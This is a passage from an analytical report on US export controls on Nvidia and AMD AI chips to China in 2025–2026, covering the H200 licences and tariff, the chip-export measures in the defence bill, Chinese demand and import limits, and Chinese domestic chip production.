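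Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries and for sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

### How the government collects 25 per cent

The 25 per cent payment is legally an import tariff, even though the chips are going to China. Trump imposed it by proclamation on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of the chips the tariff covers.

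The tariff works because the export rule sends the chips through the United States:

1. TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan, and the finished chip enters the United States for testing.
2. The importer pays 25 per cent of the chip's declared value to US customs.
3. After the laboratory has confirmed the specifications, the exporter ships the chip to China under its licence.

Shipping directly from Taiwan would avoid the tariff, but an application to do that would face the presumption of denial.

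American buyers don't pay the 25% tariff because it applies to chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation imposing this tariff rules that out, according to the accounting firm EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026).

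Another common way to avoid duty is to keep goods in a foreign-trade zone, an area inside the United States that the law treats as outside its customs territory for duty purposes. The export rule appears to rule this out too, because it requires testing within the customs territory.

The import tariff has a firmer legal basis than the H20 arrangement had, because Congress has authorised import tariffs under Section 232 and the Constitution bans taxes on exports, not imports. A challenger could still argue that it is in effect an export tax, since almost all the goods it applies to are then exported. The amount collected may also differ from the 25 per cent of sales that Trump described, because customs charges the duty on the value declared at import, which can be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

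### The licences

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, which relays a Reuters report. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the limit by August at up to 100,000 chips per company and adds that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. That condition is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, although BIS can make exceptions.

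Official figures came out in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. The records show that BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives totals for four of the buyers:

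| Company | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

These totals don't fit a uniform allowance of either 100,000 or 75,000 chips. Alibaba's total matches the May report, and Tencent's is twice as large, possibly because Tencent received two licences. BIS may also have raised some allowances after May, when the published records end. More than two-thirds of the approved chips were for buyers other than these four companies.

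If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would nearly double the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which was roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. The increase would be smaller if many of the approvals were for weaker chips. BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had requested.

The January rule's volume limit gives a rough check on these figures. To export 879,000 chips, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the same models to American users. To export the full 3.4 million, they would need to have shipped 6.8 million.

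Approval also doesn't mean the chips have been delivered. The records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had so far been "minimal".

All four companies in the table are on the Pentagon's list of businesses with alleged links to the Chinese military. The January rule excludes military end users, but the Pentagon draws up its list under a different law, and being listed does not by itself block a chip sale. Critics of the licences can fairly ask why two government departments treat these companies so differently.

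### Congress and the defence bill

Congress has largely left it to the president and BIS to decide which chips need a licence. After the H200 decision, Mast proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would have Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. The version his committee approved in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2, would give lawmakers 30 days to examine a proposed licence and allow them to block it by joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so lawmakers would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale the president wanted.

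The bill's supporters then attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The bill was added alongside the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips after sale, and the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

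On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the three measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House Republicans released the full text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains all three measures and that the House could vote on it within days. The bill still needed to pass both houses and get the president's signature to become law.

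Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will deny licences for these exports, but the administration can drop that presumption at any time, as it did for the H200. The bill would remove that option for 18 months. The ban would not cover the H200, so licensed sales of that chip could continue. McGuire said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which BIS had begun to do in a narrower form in November.

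Scrutiny of the licences will probably continue whether or not the bill passes. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licensing decisions, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November. Nvidia confirmed the same day that its board had formed a National Security and Export Control Committee of independent directors.

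The table shows how the rules for Nvidia's main chips changed over the two years.

| Chip | Status at the start of 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | No licence needed | Licence needed since April 2025; BIS began granting licences in August 2025 |
| H200 | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Licence needed, with case-by-case review since January 2026 and a 25 per cent tariff |
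| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Licence needed for the B200, with a presumption of denial; B300 not yet on sale | Licence needed for both, with a presumption of denial; the defence bill would ban sales for 18 months |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Not yet on sale | Exportable, apparently without a licence |

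## How many Nvidia chips do Chinese companies want, and how many do they get?

Chinese companies have ordered far more Nvidia chips than they have received. They had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but Nvidia's accounts suggest that it has sold China only about 90,000 under US licences. Beijing's import limits are probably the main reason. By October 2026, Chinese companies had also reportedly ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards. Buyers expect to receive only about 700,000 of these by the end of 2027, mainly because Nvidia can't make enough of them.

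### The H200, from order to delivery

Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, enough to fill only about a third of the orders. The price was around $27,000 each, according to Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates*. At that price the orders were worth $54 billion, more than the roughly $50 billion that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together spent on all capital expenditure in 2025.

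BIS's January rule made licences possible, but within days Chinese customs told its agents that H200s could not enter the country. Invezz, citing Reuters, reports that officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless absolutely necessary. Officials did not make clear whether the ban was temporary and were reportedly discussing exemptions for university research.

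Much the same had happened with the H20. When Nvidia held its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in August, it had not shipped any of the chips under its new US licences. Large orders did not come in the following quarter. Nvidia blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, according to the software company VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November call.

By the summer, hardly any of the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for export had gone to China. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's testimony to Congress on 14 July covered both mainland China and Hong Kong.

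Beijing relaxed its position slightly that month. The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to James. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November. If Tencent is one of them, it has received about a fifteenth of the 150,000 chips Washington approved for it.

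Nvidia reported on 17 November that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is equal to about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, or fewer if the total includes other equipment. These sales were about half of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in early 2025, before the US government restricted that chip.

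Nvidia stopped the sales almost as soon as they had begun. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The most likely explanation is that Beijing was reluctant to let in large volumes. Stopping also cost Nvidia little, because the Chinese sales made up only about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion total revenue for the quarter.

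The figures in the table cover different periods, and the US licensing figures include AMD chips and possibly other Nvidia models.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| H200 orders by January 2026 | more than 2 million |
| US licence requests, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| US approvals in the same period | 879,000 |
| Likely Chinese approvals, as reported in July 2026 | possibly fewer than 200,000 |
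| Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 89,000 |
| Deliveries to several large internet companies | about 10,000 each |

### Are there really 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong?

The Reuters article in AsiaOne also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Two unnamed people gave Reuters the number. If the figure is right, Beijing is holding back more than half as much compute as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

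Nvidia's revenue is one way to test this. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $16.2 billion. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would need a licence to send the chips there, and a completed sale would count towards its licensed sales to China. The table covers the four quarters in which such sales could have happened.

| Nvidia's quarter | Evidence on licensed H200 sales to China | Implied number of chips |
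|---|---|---|
| To 25 January 2026 | The BIS rule was in force for only the last ten days or so | Close to none |
| To 26 April 2026 | Kessler testified in July that very few had shipped | Close to none |
| To 26 July 2026 | The same testimony covers all but the last 12 days | Close to none |
| To 25 October 2026 | Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales | About 89,000 |

The stockpile would have cost nearly seven times as much as Nvidia's reported sales. A discount can't explain the gap, because Nvidia would have had to sell the chips for only $4,000 each.

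Nvidia's forecast gives a second, rougher check. In its August results, Nvidia (2026) predicted revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter to October, assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China. Actual revenue was $7.8 billion higher. Even if H200 sales to China made up the whole difference, they would come to about 290,000 chips, less than half the reported stockpile. The number could be higher if sales elsewhere fell short of the forecast.

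The chips could be in Hong Kong but still unsold. A company normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so until then the chips would count as inventory. Nvidia keeps about 75 per cent of its revenue after production costs, which suggests that 600,000 H200s would cost about $4 billion to make. It held $31.6 billion of inventory in July, so that amount would not stand out in its accounts. But Nvidia would have taken a large risk by sending so many unsold chips to a place where they might get stuck. If the chips had passed through the United States for testing, the importer could also have owed up to $4 billion in tariffs.

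Other companies could have bought the chips elsewhere and moved them to Hong Kong without a licence, and Nvidia's figure for licensed sales would not include them. That would be smuggling on an enormous scale. Epoch AI's median estimate of all compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers also have little reason to wait in Hong Kong for an official import permit.

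The sources may also have counted chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese customers rather than chips in warehouses, which is plausible given how many chips US licences covered. A real but smaller stockpile would also fit the other evidence. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance reportedly has to stay outside the mainland, and Hong Kong is a convenient place to keep them because it is a separate customs territory.

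Nvidia's accounts therefore support a backlog of at most tens of thousands of sold H200s. A stockpile of 600,000 is possible only if most of the chips are unsold or unlicensed, and there is no public evidence that they are.

### Six million orders for a workstation card

While the H200s were held up, Chinese companies turned to the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia can apparently export without a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million by October 2026, at about $11,400 each. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, puts total Chinese orders at more than six million.

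Nvidia has told customers that it can't guarantee to fill these orders. One of the sources said that buyers might receive 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for. Another said that Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Even if China received all of them, half of its orders would remain unfilled.

Nvidia has better uses for its manufacturing capacity. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that two of the Reuters sources expect the company to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, its next data-centre generation, from 2027. Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027.

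Bloomberg published a more detailed schedule on 4 November. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) summarises it:

- several thousand cards by the end of 2026
- tens of thousands more around February 2027
- about 700,000 in total by the end of 2027, if Nvidia raises production as expected

The first two batches come to roughly 1 per cent of the six million cards ordered. Many headlines used that figure, but it covers only about four months. The 700,000 cards would fill nearly 12 per cent of the orders, slightly more than the 5 to 10 per cent in the Reuters report. The two reports are broadly consistent, although the longer forecast could change with Nvidia's production plans.

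They also agree on the size of the orders. There is no sign that orders doubled in two weeks, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* treats Bloomberg's total of $70 billion as an increase from the $35 billion reported in October. The earlier sum covered only the three largest buyers, and six million cards at $11,400 each already came to about $68 billion.

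### What orders and prices show about demand

A buyer who expects a supplier to ration a product has a reason to order more than it needs. If Nvidia fills the same share of every order, a company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to get 10 per cent of its order should ask for a million. If the expected share falls to 5 per cent, it should ask for two million to get the same 100,000. Its competitors do the same, which pushes the share down further. Supply chain researchers call this the rationing game.

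In the extreme case, if every buyer expected to receive only 10 per cent of its order, orders for six million cards would reflect a need for 600,000. Real demand is probably well above that, because a company that orders ten times what it needs could have to pay for all of it if supply improves. How much buyers exaggerate depends on how easily they can cancel. Some may also place the same order with several distributors and keep whichever delivery comes first.

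Capital budgets roughly indicate what the companies could afford. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend a little over half of its 2026 budget on AI chips. If Alibaba and Tencent spent a similar share, the three would have about $48 billion a year for all AI chips. They could pay for $35 billion of RTX PRO 5500s, especially if deliveries ran through 2027, but they would have little left for Huawei's chips or H200s.

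The orders for the remaining three million cards are harder to believe. They would cost other Chinese buyers about $34 billion, and few of those companies have anything like that much to spend. Baidu's total capital spending in 2024 was little more than $1 billion. Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, disclosed in October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, which would cost about $230 million at the reported price. It would take 150 purchases of that size to reach three million. Tansun warned investors that shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery, according to 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*.

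The H200 orders from January and the RTX PRO 5500 orders from October should not be added together either. Many companies placed both, and some probably ordered the workstation card because they couldn't get the H200.

Unofficial prices are separate evidence of scarcity, because buyers can't inflate them by placing large orders they expect to go unfilled. One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $900,000, or $112,000 per chip including the rest of the server. The eight chips alone would cost $216,000 at Nvidia's reported price. Servers with Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

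EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* points out that the H200 figure is an asking price and doesn't prove that anyone paid it. The article also describes a more formal record. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US export restrictions, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each (about $65,000, or 2.4 times Nvidia's reported price). The cards fit standard slots and are easier to install in small numbers than the linked chips in an eight-chip server. The record doesn't show whether the cards were delivered or where they came from.

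Both prices suggest that some Chinese buyers would pay far more than Nvidia charges. They don't show how many chips those buyers want, because a few customers willing to pay high prices can push up prices in a small market. Even if demand stayed the same, tighter enforcement against smuggling or more expensive memory and other server parts could also raise prices. Still, the price would be unlikely to triple if a large surplus of H200s were available in the mainland.

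### How many RTX PRO 5500s would replace an H200?

Export controls limit chip performance, so buyers look for the best product below the limit. Nvidia's Chinese customers bought the A800, the H800 and the H20 before turning to a workstation card. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* cites a report that they bought a million export-compliant Nvidia chips in one year. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's AI data-centre chip market fell to effectively nothing, but that market may not include workstation and gaming cards.

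Buyers' interest in a weaker chip depends on what else they expect to get. In 2025 they largely avoided the RTX 6000D, an earlier workstation card that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. According to 권, they considered it too expensive for its performance. Stan adds that they were hoping for permission to buy a better chip. That hope faded as the restrictions continued. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX 6000D, and the card's price in China has reportedly doubled. The RTX PRO 5500 offers similar performance.

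For inference, it takes between three and five RTX PRO 5500s to replace one H200. The number depends on which part of the chip limits the work:

- The H200's memory is 3.4 times as fast, so about 3.4 cards can read the same amount of data per second.
- Its arithmetic is about 3.3 times as fast, if Nvidia has held the card's TPP just below 4,800.
- When each card holds its own copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, it has 14 gigabytes left to store users' conversations. The H200 has 71 gigabytes left, so it can serve as many conversations as five cards.

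Operators can avoid the repeated copies by splitting one model across several cards. Four cards together have 336 gigabytes of memory and read it slightly faster than one H200. They have to exchange results at every layer of the model, about 160 times per token for a typical model of this size. Each exchange carries only about 16 kilobytes per user, so even an ordinary PCIe connection can handle the volume. The delay in starting each exchange matters more and slows the response somewhat.

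At official prices, inference costs more on the RTX PRO 5500 than on the H200. Matching the H200's memory speed takes about $39,000 of RTX cards, compared with $27,000 for the H200, and the extra cards need more servers and electricity. But few Chinese companies can buy an H200 at that price, and on the unofficial market it costs $112,000. The RTX cards are cheap by comparison, even after adding the cost of servers. This helps explain why Chinese companies want so many of these cards, which US buyers would rarely choose for a data centre.

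These cards are much less suitable for large training runs. Training also requires storing a record of recent adjustments and other working data for each parameter, which commonly brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model then needs about 1,120 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. Eight H200s in one server can barely hold that much, and it would take 14 RTX PRO 5500s to do the same.

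The bigger problem is communication between the chips. During inference, the chips exchange results for one new token per user at a time, while in training they process thousands of tokens together and send results forwards and backwards through the model. Suppose eight H200s split every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model and train on a passage of 8,192 tokens. At top speed, the arithmetic takes about 0.4 seconds. Each chip also sends roughly 75 gigabytes to the others, which takes under 0.2 seconds over NVLink. About 27 RTX PRO 5500s could do the arithmetic in the same time. But even if all 27 cards could fit in one machine, the exchange would take about 1.3 seconds over PCIe, so the cards would be idle most of the time.

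Engineers can reduce this traffic by giving each card a few whole layers instead of a slice of every layer. But cards then have to wait for work from earlier layers, and separate copies of the model still need to share their adjustments. Replacing 10,000 H200s would also take at least 33,000 cards, with more connections and more chances for hardware to fail. Smaller models and light adjustments to existing ones are much easier. Three sources told Reuters that the Chinese buyers plan to use the cards mainly for inference, so they seem to recognise these limits.

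If all 700,000 expected cards arrive by the end of 2027, they would provide as much inference capacity as 140,000 to 210,000 H200s, more than Nvidia's licensed H200 sales have provided so far. But they would do little to ease the shortage of training compute that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, described in November.

### Why Beijing limits imports

The Chinese government has not publicly explained its limits on the H200. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the main planning agency) did not respond when Reuters asked about the stockpile. Officials have been more open about Nvidia's chips in general and about China's industrial goals.

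Their most specific public complaint concerns security. On 31 July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in that chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to include location tracking, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator has not published technical evidence of one. However, the US defence bill's provisions on tracking chips after sale could strengthen the regulator's argument.

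Chinese leaders have also said publicly that they want to depend less on foreign technology. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, that China must master advanced chips and build an independent and controllable system of AI hardware and software. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies. These statements set a direction for policy but include no target for H200 imports.

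The US government's decisions give China a practical reason to worry about depending on Nvidia. A Chinese company that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software could suddenly lose access to new chips at any time, as happened with the H20 ban in April 2025. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, added to the concern in July 2025 when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

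Outside observers put more weight on protecting the market for Chinese chips. This explanation fits well with the policy that The Information reported, under which officials would let companies import some H200s for training, where domestic chips are weakest, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. Judged by memory bandwidth, one H200 can do about as much inference as one and a half of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. If China imported 600,000 H200s for inference, they could therefore replace about 900,000 of Huawei's chips, and Huawei would lose the revenue and the customers who help it improve its software.

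Protection of domestic producers and concern about dependence explain that division better than security does. Security could explain part of it, because inference chips handle users' data every day, but officials who seriously feared a backdoor in the H200 would be unlikely to let China's leading developers train their best models on it.

Invezz raises another possibility, that Beijing restricted the chips to gain an advantage before talks with Washington. The timing of the January customs order is consistent with this, but large imports were still waiting for approval in November, so bargaining is unlikely to be the only motive. Invezz also argues that state procurement rules guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever companies import. If so, Beijing can admit a limited number of H200s, roughly as it has done, without much harm to domestic producers.

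The RTX PRO 5500 could run into the same limits. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that both outdated US controls and China's own import limits were holding back American companies, according to Europa Press. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D. The RTX PRO 5500 competes directly with Chinese chips for inference, the work Beijing most wants to reserve for domestic chips. But those chips are also scarce, and blocking the card would leave Chinese companies with even less compute.

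## How many AI chips can China make itself?

Chinese designers supplied about 1.65 million AI chips to their home market in 2025, roughly two fifths of all those shipped there. Huawei, the largest of these designers, supplied half of the 1.65 million. It will probably ship between 1.1 and 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but their combined computing power will be only about 4 per cent of that of the chips Nvidia produces. The tightest constraint on Chinese production is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories are only starting to make in quantity.

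### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

The broadest figures are estimates by IDC, a market-research firm. They count chips shipped within China, regardless of how powerful each chip is. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives the figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. For the smaller companies, the 2026 figures in the table are IDC's market shares multiplied by a total of about 2 million chips.

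| Designer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | – | about 60,000 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 |

SemiAnalysis studied Huawei's supply chain and reached nearly the same total for the company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 Ascend chips, up from 507,000 in 2024. It estimates that 653,000 of the 2025 chips were the 910C, Huawei's best at the time.

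Huawei discloses little about its chip volumes. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, told journalists that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, according to the company's data. He gave no market share or method. IDC still ranks Nvidia ahead. The two claims may be compatible, because Nvidia shipped very few licensed data-centre chips to China in that half-year. Most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's figure are probably weaker cards that need no licence, or chips from unofficial channels, and Huawei may not count them.

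Forecasts that Huawei will ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 look optimistic. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that many, and Epoch AI reaches the same number by modelling Huawei's memory supply. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year, more than in the first. But Xu said in the autumn that the new 950PR, a chip mainly for inference, was still available only in small volumes. He expected large deliveries of systems using the 950DT, the training version, at the end of the year or in early 2027.

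Weak demand isn't limiting China's production of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders it already has. Its 910C had sold out by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Smaller designers have picked up some of the orders. Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and had handed over some chips it meant to use itself.

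### Fabrication and yield

Most Chinese AI chips depend on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's leading contract chipmaker. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a step called lithography. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government, under US pressure, has never let it ship one to China.

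SMIC relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light. It prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

In October 2022 the United States also restricted American tools for etching, coating and inspecting advanced chips. Patel and colleagues describe large gaps in these controls. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US rules about six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. In September 2025, ASML could still ship its NXT:1980, a DUV machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips, to some SMIC factories.

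Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, depends heavily on size. If defects fall at random, the share of processors without one is e^(−A×D), where A is the processor's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres, and each 950 has two of about 400. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, but 0.2 per square centimetre will do as an illustration:

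- At 665 square millimetres, about 80 pieces fit on a wafer and 26 per cent work, enough for ten or eleven 910Cs.
- At 400 square millimetres, about 143 fit and 45 per cent work, enough for 32 of the 950s.

The 950 has two thirds of the 910C's TPP, but on these numbers a wafer of 950s yields twice as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs. This makes Huawei's decision to replace its best chip with a weaker one easier to understand.

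At that yield, 10,000 wafers a month would be enough for 3.8 million 950s a year. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have six times that capacity for advanced chips in 2026, so wafer supply alone would not limit Huawei to 1.5 million. But SMIC also uses those lines to make phone processors and other designers' chips. Yu Chengdong, another senior Huawei executive, said in September 2026 that China's advanced capacity could not keep up with demand, including demand for Ascend chips.

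### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei has relied largely on foreign memory for its recent chips. On 2 December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, and China accumulated about 13 million in total. Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for 1.6 million chips.

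They expected the stock to run out around the end of 2025. They forecast that Chinese factories would then make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and that Huawei's output would fall. Its output rose instead, and IDC's count for six months is about twice the number of chips they thought domestic HBM could support in a year.

Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. The chip probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones, which ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory, can produce in volume. The evidence is indirect. In a picture said to be of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the processor to be HBM, and the chip's bandwidth is only 1,600 GB/s, half the 910C's. Low bandwidth matters less when a chip reads a user's prompt than when it writes an answer, because it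 processes the prompt's tokens together but writes the answer one token at a time. Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which reaches 4,000 GB/s.

CXMT has made small quantities of HBM3E, the memory used in the H200. In October 2026, it planned to start production within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Reuters for these figures. At a 25 per cent yield, CXMT must make nearly three times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number that work. Few manufacturers would start production at such a low yield if customers could buy elsewhere, and *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to China's memory shortage.

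Equipment controls slow CXMT less than they could. As of September 2025, it could still buy Japanese machines that make the vertical connections through a memory stack, and it was not on the Entity List, the US list of companies that can be supplied with most American goods only under a licence.

Prices also show the shortage. In September 2026 sellers quoted more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier. Reuters attributed the rise to memory costs. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, which would give the 950DT as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the quoted price it offers about half as much.

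### Packaging and software

Huawei can't get much more performance from smaller transistors, so it needs good packaging more than Nvidia does. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. Unless the design improves, each package would need more than three times as much silicon as the 950. One bad connection can ruin a package, along with the good processors and memory inside it.

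Export controls cover some of the best machines for bonding memory stacks, such as those made by South Korea's Hanmi. Patel and colleagues think older machines could bond the stacks more slowly at little extra cost, so this control probably matters less than the control on HBM itself.

DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, less than its TPP suggests. Software probably accounts for part of the shortfall, because Nvidia's CUDA has been in use for many more years than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. In September 2026 DeepSeek published tools that let developers use the same Python commands on both companies' chips, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the work of switching. US restrictions on chip-design software affect how Huawei designs its processors, but the US government has no comparable control over the code that runs on them.

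### Foreign foundries and the November 2026 rule

Huawei has also used processors made by TSMC, despite US rules that cut off its access in 2020. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend processors that reached Huawei in violation of export controls. Each 910C chip needs two of these processors, so that was enough for about 1.45 million chips. Huawei relied on this supply through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded.

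BIS responded in January 2025 with its Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A chip factory must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is on a list of approved or authorised companies. If the designer is not listed, the factory or the company that packages the chip can rebut the presumption with technical evidence, such as a low transistor count.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows those exceptions. The ones still open to a chip designer depend on where it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese-owned company will therefore find it harder to have an advanced chip made in Taiwan or South Korea, even through a subsidiary in a third country.

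The rule could also leave SMIC with less capacity for AI chips. Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi have had their processors made at TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend. If some of those orders move to SMIC, they will need the same machines as the AI chips.

### How does Huawei's output compare with Nvidia's?

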